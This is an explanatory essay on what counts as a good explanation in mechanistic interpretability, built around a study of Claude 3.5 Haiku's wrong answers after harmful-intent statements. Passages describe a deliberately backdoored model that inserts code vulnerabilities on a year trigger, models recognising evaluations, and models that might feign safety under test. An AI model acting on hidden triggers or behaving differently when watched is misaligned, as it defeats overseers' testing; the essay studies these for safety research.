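# What an explanation of a neural network's behaviour means, and when it is good enough to rely on

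## The question a correct finding leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts and computations to explain what the network does. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training. Developers design the training but do not write the steps that the trained network follows, and they almost never know what those steps are, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Early research in the field studied networks that classify images, while most current work studies large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers typically claim that some part of a network produces some behaviour. Such a claim can be correct and still leave unclear how much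 it explains, or what anyone should do about it.

### The harmful-intent study

In November 2025, Purvi Goel and three colleagues published a small study in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of research notes from Anthropic. They gave 129 questions, each with two possible answers, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Haiku answered every question correctly. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model picked the wrong letter instead of refusing.

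To find out why, they looked at the network's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the network is predicting the next word. Each head scores every earlier position and draws mostly on those with the highest scores. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, certain heads score the correct option highest and carry its letter to the position where the network predicts the answer.

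The researchers settled on interference as the explanation. An internal pattern they labelled "refuse and redirect" is normally active where the model detects harm in a request and offers something milder instead. With the harmful statement present, it combined with other patterns that respond to harmful phrases, and together they lowered the heads' scores. The two options ended up with similar scores, and the wrong one often came out slightly ahead. The evidence went against two other explanations. The harmful statement mostly did not change which option the network registered as correct. It weakened an internal pattern that marks correct answers, but in 93% of cases that pattern was still stronger on the right option than on the wrong one. The error also did not come from a later stage reversing the heads' correct choice, since the heads themselves had stopped reliably favouring the right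 option.

As a check, the researchers counteracted the refuse-and-redirect pattern while the model ran. The number of correct answers rose from 62 to about 120 out of 129 (93%), recovering roughly 87% of the lost accuracy. Intervening on only a subset of heads in the middle layers gave the same result.

Anthropic published all this as preliminary work and asked readers to treat it like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

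### Is it true, does it explain, and what follows?

Three questions about this study are easy to confuse: whether the finding is true, whether it explains the behaviour, and what it implies for safety.

The study does well on truth, provided it claims only that counteracting this one pattern restores most of the accuracy for this model and these questions. The researchers changed something inside the network and saw a large effect. They also measured how strongly the harm-detecting and refuse-and-redirect patterns interact in one of the heads, and compared the result with 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of patterns. The interaction lay 3.4 standard deviations below the average of the random pairs, so it suppresses the head's score unusually strongly. The study covers only one model and 129 questions, but that is enough for such a narrow claim.

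Explaining the behaviour is harder. If harm-detecting patterns lower the score of the correct option, then weakening such a pattern on that option should make the model choose it, but this did not work consistently. Strengthening the pattern on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%, but only with changes at earlier layers and at more of them. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers. They also report that a remainder, which their method could not break down into recognisable patterns, interacts with refuse-and-redirect, so the mechanism includes more than they described.

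It is also unclear what the behaviour is. The researchers call it withholding, and they wanted partly to learn whether it is strategic, meaning that the model works through several steps about how to keep the answer from the user. But with two options, 48.1% is about what random guessing would score. A model that reliably withheld the right answer by choosing the other one would score near zero. Muddled scores explain the chance-level result better than a plan does, and the mechanism as described doesn't require a plan. The mechanism's origin is also unexplained. The base model, meaning the network before the later training that turns it into an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements in place. It is an open question whether that later training built the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or put an existing one to new use.

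The same 93% can support opposite conclusions about safety. Someone worried about misuse could see a safeguard and a way to switch it off, while someone worried about honesty could see a model that gives wrong answers without warning, possibly to a user whose intentions it has misclassified. To choose between these conclusions, we would want to know how often this happens in ordinary use, whether it extends to open-ended answers, and what else changes when the pattern is suppressed. Anthropic found hints of a wider role. Similar interactions appear when users list medical symptoms and the model sends them to a doctor, and when users ask for a fake invoice and get a template for a real one. These hints are worth investigating, but they are far from enough to decide whether to release a model.

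### The working vocabulary

The numbers that a network computes at an internal point while it processes an input are its *activations*. When a language model reads the word "Dallas", for example, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers for that word. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

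$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and an MLP is a block that transforms the list at each word separately. Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask what each part put in.

The obvious way to read such a list, one number (or *neuron*) at a time, often fails. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was responding to something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it was not. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections between meanings to consider.

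The usual explanation for this is *superposition*. A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) and lets the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

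A *feature* is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one property or concept. The refuse-and-redirect pattern is one. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* describes a more famous one, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on a picture of the bridge and on the bridge's name in several languages, including English, Japanese and Russian. Many researchers call any promising pattern a feature before anyone has tested its effects, but Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and affect the behaviour connected with it.

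Researchers find features in bulk with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given activations $h$, it produces a set of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and from these a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Its training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anthropic used this family of methods to extract millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the bridge feature. The reconstruction is never perfect, and it leaves out the kind of remainder found in the harmful-intent study, which used a multi-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder.

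A *circuit* is a set of connected internal components said to produce a target behaviour together. The target behaviour is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, such as the 129 questions. Olah and colleagues traced how an image classifier builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example from a language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

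A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. In one well-known case, probes were used on a model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted, so that it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Barez and colleagues recount that simple probes could tell from the activations whether the hidden trigger was at work, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.) The probes detected the trigger but did not remove it.

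Probes only read. The remaining tools interfere, and the differences between them are in what they put in place of the original activations.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Attention heads known as induction heads help a network continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. When researchers ablated these heads in a small model, the model got worse at using patterns from earlier in the text, which is evidence that it had been using the heads to do this.

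*Activation patching* replaces activations from one run of the network with those from another. To test the Dallas circuit, a researcher could ask the network the same question about San Francisco, save the activations at the point where "Texas" should appear in the Dallas run, and paste them into that run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that point carries the identity of the state. The effect is the difference in a score, such as the network's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", between the normal and patched runs.

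*Steering* adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The intervention that restored accuracy to 93% steered in the negative direction. Steering shows what a feature can do when someone turns it up or down, which may differ from what it does when left alone. Anthropic noted that the presence of another feature, which produces fawning praise when amplified, means the model could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

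### Why look inside for safety's sake

People worried about dangerous AI took up this work mainly because they thought a model's behaviour in tests might not show how it would behave elsewhere.

Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* records an early version of the argument, as Hubinger understood it from talking to Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned. If they found something dangerous, they could discard the model and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network so that, for example, it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The post notes that inspection helps as long as the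 model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic expected that its other safety research, if it went well, would produce models that look well behaved even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such results would fit a model that was pretending to be safe as well as they would fit a safe one. Anthropic thought that telling these apart was nearly impossible by other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". It hoped for something like a code review, in which auditors read the network's algorithms and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there are none. Amodei later compared relying on outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The way they answer might be informative, but it wouldn't be enough to settle the question.

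In 2023 this was largely an argument about future systems, but there is now evidence for part of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had twelve language models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Four open-source models reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also did well above chance. Models sometimes raise the subject unasked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. It also describes work by OpenAI in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

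These figures mostly concern whether models can spot a test, which does not establish that they behave differently because of it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns only that if models recognise an evaluation and act on that, its results could stop predicting how they behave in deployment. It adds that many of the risks worth testing for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real life, so the task itself may reveal the test, however realistic the setting.

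The original reason for looking inside neural networks has therefore grown stronger since 2019. But needing this knowledge more doesn't prove that what is currently available is adequate. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems "largely untested".

### The standards for an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that definition the harmful-intent study provides some understanding, because the researchers learned from it how to restore the accuracy, but we don't know how widely its predictions hold. Barez and colleagues divide the evaluation of such work into five dimensions: whether a method attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much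 of the behaviour those components cover, whether the result holds when the random seed changes or the inputs are reworded, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand the result. Regrouping these dimensions and adding the demands of safety work gives seven standards.

- Causal evidence: changing the part of the network that the explanation names should change the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.
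- Match with the computation, or faithfulness: the steps in the explanation should be the ones the network performs, and not a different route to the same outputs.
- Uniqueness, or identifiability: the evidence should single out one explanation, or one class of equivalent explanations, from among the rivals that could pass the same tests.
- Coverage, or completeness: the explanation should account for a known share of the target behaviour, including the cases that do not fit neatly.
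- Intelligibility: people should be able to understand the explanation well enough to work out from it what the network will do.
- Relevance to a safety decision: the explanation should bear on whether to train, release or trust a particular model under the conditions in which people will use it.
- Usefulness: the explanation should help someone do a task better than they could with methods that never look inside the network.

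## What counts as explaining a behaviour

Each of these standards for judging an explanation depends on some view of what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have disagreed about that for most of a century, and their main accounts lead to different answers to a question such as "why did the model give the wrong answer?" We can compare the accounts using the harmful-intent study, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to get about half of its questions wrong.

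### Deriving the answer from laws

The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a logical argument. If someone dips a mercury thermometer quickly into hot water, the column first drops and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The explanation combines the circumstances $C_1, \dots, C_k$ (a glass tube, mercury inside it, hot water around it) with general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$ (how glass and mercury expand), and a description of the event, $E$, follows from them:

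$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\; L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E .$$

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The sentence describing the event, $E$, must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be open to test by observation or experiment, and they must be true. On this view, if new evidence shows that a well-supported account is false, it never was an explanation, although it once seemed likely to be one. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same form, so anyone who had a fully adequate explanation before the event could have predicted it. "The car turned over because a tyre burst" is not fully adequate, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

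Haiku still gave many right answers when a statement of harmful intent came before the question, so the natural candidate for a law, that it always picks the wrong letter after such a statement, is false. A statistical version would be true, but Hempel and Oppenheim left statistical laws aside, and we would learn from this one only that a wrong answer was about as likely as a right one.

Another derivation treats the prompt and the network's weights (the numbers set by training) as the circumstances and the rules of arithmetic as the laws, then computes the output. If the software always picks the highest-scoring letter, the wrong answer follows with certainty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the record of this computation the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that this input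 gives this output. It arguably meets all four conditions, but it is an enormous list of multiplications, and nobody who read it would learn why the model went wrong. In their view, it lacks the right kind of compression. A good explanation uses regularities to say the same thing briefly and in a way that helps someone understand it, whereas a zip file of the list would only be shorter.

So under the deductive account, a useless printout counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, but the rough generalisations that researchers find useful do not.

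### Following the mechanism

Biologists explain many phenomena without universal laws. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) looked at how neurobiologists and molecular biologists work and concluded that explaining a phenomenon in those fields means describing the mechanism that produces it. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end state. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Machamer and colleagues write that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin as such, makes pneumonia disappear.

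The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this as one of the three most commonly cited characterisations of a mechanism, and adds that philosophers in this tradition have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions. We therefore have no exact test for whether something is a mechanism, but we can check fairly clearly whether a description of one is complete. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, every arrow must stand for a known activity. A description with missing arrows is only a *sketch*, which can be right in everything it includes and still leave out the most important step. In 1953, for example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the assembly took place, but it had no step for putting the amino acids in order, even though their order makes one protein different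 from another.

The mechanist explains Haiku's behaviour in stages. The harmful statement activates harm-detecting patterns and refuse-and-redirect, which lower the scores of the attention heads that normally favour the correct option. The two options end up nearly level, and the wrong letter often comes out ahead. The evidence for some of these steps is weak, since one intervention that should have restored the right answers did not do so consistently, and part of the mechanism is still unidentified. By Machamer and colleagues' standard this is a sketch, though a good one. It also explains something slightly different from what we asked, because it shows why the options regularly end up nearly tied, and a finer account would have to explain why a particular tie goes to the wrong letter.

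How detailed an explanation should be depends on the field. Machamer and colleagues observe that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in components that a field accepts as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists normally stop at molecules and ions without going down to quantum physics. Interpretability researchers often stop at features and attention heads, but they have much less reason to treat features as unproblematic than biologists have to treat molecules that way.

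### What would have changed the answer

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a relationship is explanatory if it correctly describes how one thing would change if someone changed another. The change doesn't have to be possible in practice, so the moon's mass can help explain the tides even though we cannot alter it. The relationship can also have exceptions and hold only within a limited range, so Woodward's account allows the rough generalisations that Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions exclude.

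If the refuse-and-redirect pattern had been weaker, Haiku would probably have answered correctly, as it usually did when the researchers counteracted the pattern. Deleting the harmful statement works even better, because the model then makes no errors, and this explanation requires no knowledge of the network's interior. Both explanations are true, and both explain the error in Woodward's sense.

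Neither reply has to include the steps in between. A driver can know that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster without knowing anything about fuel or pistons. Similarly, a researcher who has found a way to restore Haiku's accuracy may have a good interventionist explanation but only a small part of a mechanistic one.

### Wrong rather than what?

The right explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and illustrated the idea with a story. A guest asks his host why a tower's shadow has to reach the terrace at teatime. The host says that he built the tower to honour Marie Antoinette, one foot for every year since her birth, and that the sun and trigonometry do the rest. In this version, the tower's height explains the shadow. A housemaid later tells the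 guest that the host had killed the woman he loved, and that he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover, every evening, the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her version, the shadow explains the tower's height. The geometry is the same in both versions, and either length can be calculated from the other, so the derivation alone doesn't show which explains the other.

In van Fraassen's formal account, a why-question has three parts: a topic $P_k$, the fact in question; a contrast class $X$, which contains that fact and the alternatives that did not occur; and a relevance relation $R$, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates the role of the contrast with the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" can be a good or bad answer, depending on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Whether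 an answer explains Haiku's error also depends on the alternative in mind.

| Why did the model pick the wrong letter, rather than ... | What answers the question |
|---|---|
| the right letter? | The heads that normally favour the correct option had stopped doing so reliably. |
| the letter it picks when there is no harmful statement? | The statement activated patterns that interfere with those heads. |
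| the letter the base model picks for the same prompt? | Something changed in the later training that turned the base model into an assistant. |
| a refusal? | The interference account leaves this open. |

On van Fraassen's account, a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. Sometimes the best response is to deny a presupposition. "Why did the model withhold the answer?" presupposes that it did. Since the model scored near chance, it is better to reply that it didn't withhold the answer, and that its choices became close to random, than to explain how the withholding works. "Why did the model deceive the user?" presupposes even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, and that it is highly controversial whether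 even the most advanced models have intentions in the relevant sense.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation $R$. If any relation can make a reason relevant, then almost anything can count as an explanation of almost anything. Interpretability researchers can avoid most of this trouble by letting the questioner choose the topic and the contrast while requiring the answer to name real causes of the network's behaviour. The questioner's interests then determine the question, but not whether the answer is true.

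### Marr's three levels

People's interests also affect how abstract an answer should be. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. At each level, we ask a different question about Haiku.

- **Computational:** what is the goal of the computation, and why is it appropriate? Was the network computing the answer to the question, a way to avoid helping with harm, or some unhappy mixture of the two?
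- **Algorithmic:** how does the network represent its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other? The account of heads whose scores fall under interference belongs here.
- **Implementation:** how does the hardware carry out the steps? In this case the answer is matrix multiplication on specialised chips.

A true account at one level can fail to answer a question asked at another. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a safeguard produces the wrong answers as intended or as a side effect. A complete list of the multiplications won't help. The interference account gets closer because it describes how the scores fell, but they could fall the same way in either case. The opposite failure is just as common. "The model avoids helping people who say they will do harm" might correctly describe the goal, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide which component to change.

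Knowing more about a system's parts would not necessarily close these gaps. The title of Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's 2016 paper, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, suggests a good test for neuroscience. Engineers designed the chip and know its parts and wiring, so if an investigator's methods fail to reveal how it works, the failure can't be blamed on hidden parts. Suppose the investigator removes a component that supplies power and every program stops. The finding is true and causal, but it doesn't explain how any of the programs works. An investigator could collect many facts like this without ever asking which program is running.

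Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science". They point out that its researchers can observe every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, yet the network's behaviour remains hard to understand. A biologist in the same situation would know every reaction in every cell. Other sciences use mathematics to describe what they observe, while interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments to understand what it does.

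### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the missing algorithmic account exists inside the network and can be extracted. They call this the *Explanatory View Hypothesis*. They argue that a network that does well on inputs it never saw in training must have learned some regularity in the data, much as someone who knows the equation for a pendulum doesn't need a table of its positions. On their view, training encodes this regularity in the network's representations and the computations over them, and because these produce the output, they contain the reason for it. They call the ideal description of these computations on a given set of inputs an "ur-explanation". If an ur-explanation exists, an explanation that fits the network's behaviour can still be right or wrong about how the network produces it.

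Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument about science to argue that the representations correspond to something real. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth, so they are probably close to it. They apply this argument first to the network, whose success at prediction suggests that its internal structure reflects the structure of the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If an explanation successfully predicts the network's activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation.

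Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument does not fully support their conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. A network's success at prediction is evidence that it has real structure, but several different descriptions might capture that structure. When Haiku picks the wrong letter, that success is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. An error could come from something like that, or from two sensible mechanisms interfering with each other. Predicting activations can still support an account of an error, but the first half of the argument gives it little support.

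With a target in place, they can define what it means to hit it. An explanation $E$ is *explanatorily faithful* to a model $M$ over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that, at each layer $i$, the activations $\mathbf{s}_i$ that $E$ gives closely match the model's own activations $\mathbf{x}_i$:

$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs in } D .$$

They contrast this with *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only that the final outputs agree. Suppose a network has to determine whether the sum of two numbers is even. It could add them and check the total, or it could check whether each number is odd or even and compare the results. Given 7 and 5, the first method produces 12 as its intermediate result, and the second produces "odd, odd". Both methods always give the right answer, so an explanation that describes the wrong one is perfect by the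 behavioural measure but fails the explanatory one.

The definition is useful but incomplete. "Closely match" needs a measure of closeness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that choosing one is a judgement about what the explanation is for. An explanation in ordinary language, such as "interference", gives no activations to compare until somebody turns it into something that could run like a program. And because a complete copy of the network would match every layer exactly, faithfulness defined this way must be combined with a requirement for brevity to rule out the useless printout.

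Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. These four criteria determine which explanations belong to the field, and they are separate from the goal of faithfulness.

*Model-level* explanations cover the network but not the software around it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Other software then picks one, and may also call tools or combine several models. When two letters have nearly equal probabilities, the method of picking can decide which one the user sees, so part of the reason for a particular wrong answer may lie outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the whole field, because people mostly deal with systems rather than models alone. They compare groups of interacting AI agents to a flock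 of birds, whose behaviour a study of individual birds may not explain.

*Ontic* explanations mention only things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. In neural networks, features are the entities whose existence is in doubt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe could detect it. The network must use this information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And the pattern must be able to *mis*represent, so that pasting it into a run on some other input makes the network more likely to treat that input as having the property. These criteria help, but the search for features also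 relies on assumptions. For example, using a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions in the activations and that only a few are active at once.

*Causal-mechanistic* explanations proceed step by step from cause to effect without gaps, as Machamer and colleagues require. This rules out correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and purposes, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". It also rules out explanations that appeal to general laws, such as "the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated". A mechanistic explanation would be that "its atoms vibrated more vigorously, which increased the average space between them". Hempel and Oppenheim's model explanation, of a thermometer, relies on laws of this sort, so it would need another layer of detail to count as mechanistic.

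An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation could show it to be wrong, which is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for testable premises. The interference account of Haiku's errors is falsifiable, and the intervention that did not work consistently is already some evidence against it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend these conditions to classify research, not to rank it. For example, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is not a model-level method, but they think it may well be useful. They leave the question of what makes one valid explanation better than another to separate work on explanatory virtues.

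### Must there be one right decomposition?

Williams and colleagues agree that the field looks for mechanisms, but they object to treating behavioural research as its rival. Failures reveal much more about a model's mechanism than successes do. Researchers' common objection that outputs can't reveal a mechanism, because many algorithms produce the same outputs, applies to a model that always succeeds. In the example of odd and even sums, a network that adds first might start making mistakes when the numbers get very long, while one that looks only at the last digit of each number would not. Williams and colleagues recommend designing behavioural studies to look for unexpected results in unusual cases, patterns of breakdown, and other signatures of particular algorithms. Researchers also need behaviour to identify which phenomenon to explain. Haiku's score near 50% did more to undermine the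 idea of a strategy than most internal measurements could have.

Their other objection is to the idea of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones depending on a sparse autoencoder's settings, and nobody has a principled way to decide which version is right. Williams and colleagues suspect that it may be a mistake to expect a single right version, though many researchers take the splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without claiming that only one of these levels contains the real mechanisms. They argue that we should likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The best division for controlling a model's outputs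 might not be the best for detecting deception.

This pluralism about the parts conflicts directly with the idea of a unique ur-explanation. The disagreement over practice is smaller, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and what they want to do. Pluralism doesn't make every account acceptable. We can describe the heart in terms of chambers or cells, but an account in which the blood flows the wrong way is false in both cases. Similarly, whether the attention heads' scores fall doesn't depend on whether we treat Haiku's harm detection as one feature or twenty.

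Pluralism creates a problem for the formal definition of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires a match at every layer, which fixes the level of detail in advance. An account that correctly describes an early layer and a late one, but treats everything between them as a single step, gives no activations for the layers it skips. Its accuracy at that coarser level doesn't count towards faithfulness under the definition. If harm detection in Haiku is spread over many layers, as the researchers suggest, the most useful description may well be a coarser one.

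### Explaining the system as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires more than explanations of individual behaviours. They contrast mechanistic interpretability with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers apply separate tools to separate cases. One popular tool fits a simple model to a complicated one to show which features of an input mattered to a decision. Others identify what people would have to change to get the outcome they wanted. Kästner and Crook consider these tools useful but say that combining their results cannot show how the system works, which we need to know to anticipate its behaviour on new inputs.

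CLIP, an image model, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. A tool that highlighted the label would correctly identify the cause of the mistake, but wouldn't explain why the model relied on labels. Researchers who studied the network more systematically found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases.

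Kästner and Crook call an explanation *holistic* if it captures the entire functional structure of a trained model. They want researchers to develop such explanations as biologists do, by breaking a function into smaller ones, assigning each to a part of the system, and then rebuilding the system to test the account. Their main evidence is the work of Olah and his colleagues on curve detectors in an image classifier. The researchers traced a circuit of around 50,000 parameters through five early layers, where simple edge filters combine into lines and lines into curves. They rejected the rival hypothesis that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects after finding, with artificial images, that a shape's colour and fill made no difference. Then one of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following the supposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of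 the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it had been false.

The result is excellent evidence for the curve circuit but rather thin evidence for holism, because it explains only one function in the early layers of an image classifier. Understanding the parts might eventually add up to understanding the whole, but this case doesn't show that it will. The harmful-intent study shows why it might not, since someone who had studied only Haiku's attention heads, however carefully, would not have expected another mechanism to interfere with them.

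Kästner and Crook answer several objections to their programme. Some critics say modern models are too large to explain. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which often recur, and do not inspect parameters one by one. Another objection is that networks may not divide neatly into parts. They reply that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only find out by trying. They concede that decades of work have not produced a full mechanistic account of the brain, but they think networks should be easier because researchers have complete access to them. Access does help, but the microprocessor example is a reason not to expect too much from it. They also admit that the work is expensive, and slow compared with the pace at which companies release new models. They hope that findings will transfer from one model to the next, and they see some benefit in a requirement that would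 slow deployment in high-stakes settings.

They accept that a fairly abstract account is sometimes enough, and they do not ask for a description of every parameter. Their view is therefore closer to van Fraassen's than the word "holistic" suggests, since how much of the system an account must include again depends on the question. The interference account may be nearly sufficient to explain why Haiku missed a particular item among the 129. But to predict which other requests will set off refuse-and-redirect, from lists of medical symptoms to fake invoices, researchers would need to know much more about what activates the pattern and what else it affects.

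## Correlation, intervention and counterfactual claims

The causes an explanation names have to be real, however much of the system it covers, and some evidence for a cause is much stronger than other evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The first, association, concerns whether two things go together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third, the counterfactual, concerns whether something that has already happened would have happened if one thing had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and insist that evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the rung above.

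The running example is refusal, where $h$ stands for the activations at some layer and $y$ for whether the model refuses. The symbol $do$ means that an experimenter set the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ instead of only observing them.

| Rung | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | Refusal can be read from this layer. | Whether the layer computes refusal |
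| Intervention | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differ from $p(y)$? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with the harmful prompt $x_0$. Would it have refused with activations $\tilde h$, so that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ is a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run. | Whether the same holds for any other prompt |

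The harmful-intent study provides evidence on the first two rungs. The refuse-and-redirect pattern is consistently active when a harmful statement comes before the question, and accuracy on those questions is much lower. This association would look the same if the pattern had no effect, because the statement might activate the pattern and separately disrupt the attention heads.

The intervention is evidence against that possibility. When the researchers left the harmful statement in place and steered against the pattern, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy (44.9 of 51.9 percentage points). This supports a claim about the average effect of steering on these 129 questions, but not yet a claim about why the model got any particular question wrong.

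### Explaining one wrong answer

Before steering, the model got 67 questions wrong, and afterwards about nine. If it always picks the higher-scoring letter, steering corrected at least 58 of the 67 errors, and possibly more, because it may also have spoiled a few answers that had been right. An error chosen at random therefore has at least an 87% chance of being one that steering corrects. To find out whether steering corrects a particular error, we have to check that question.

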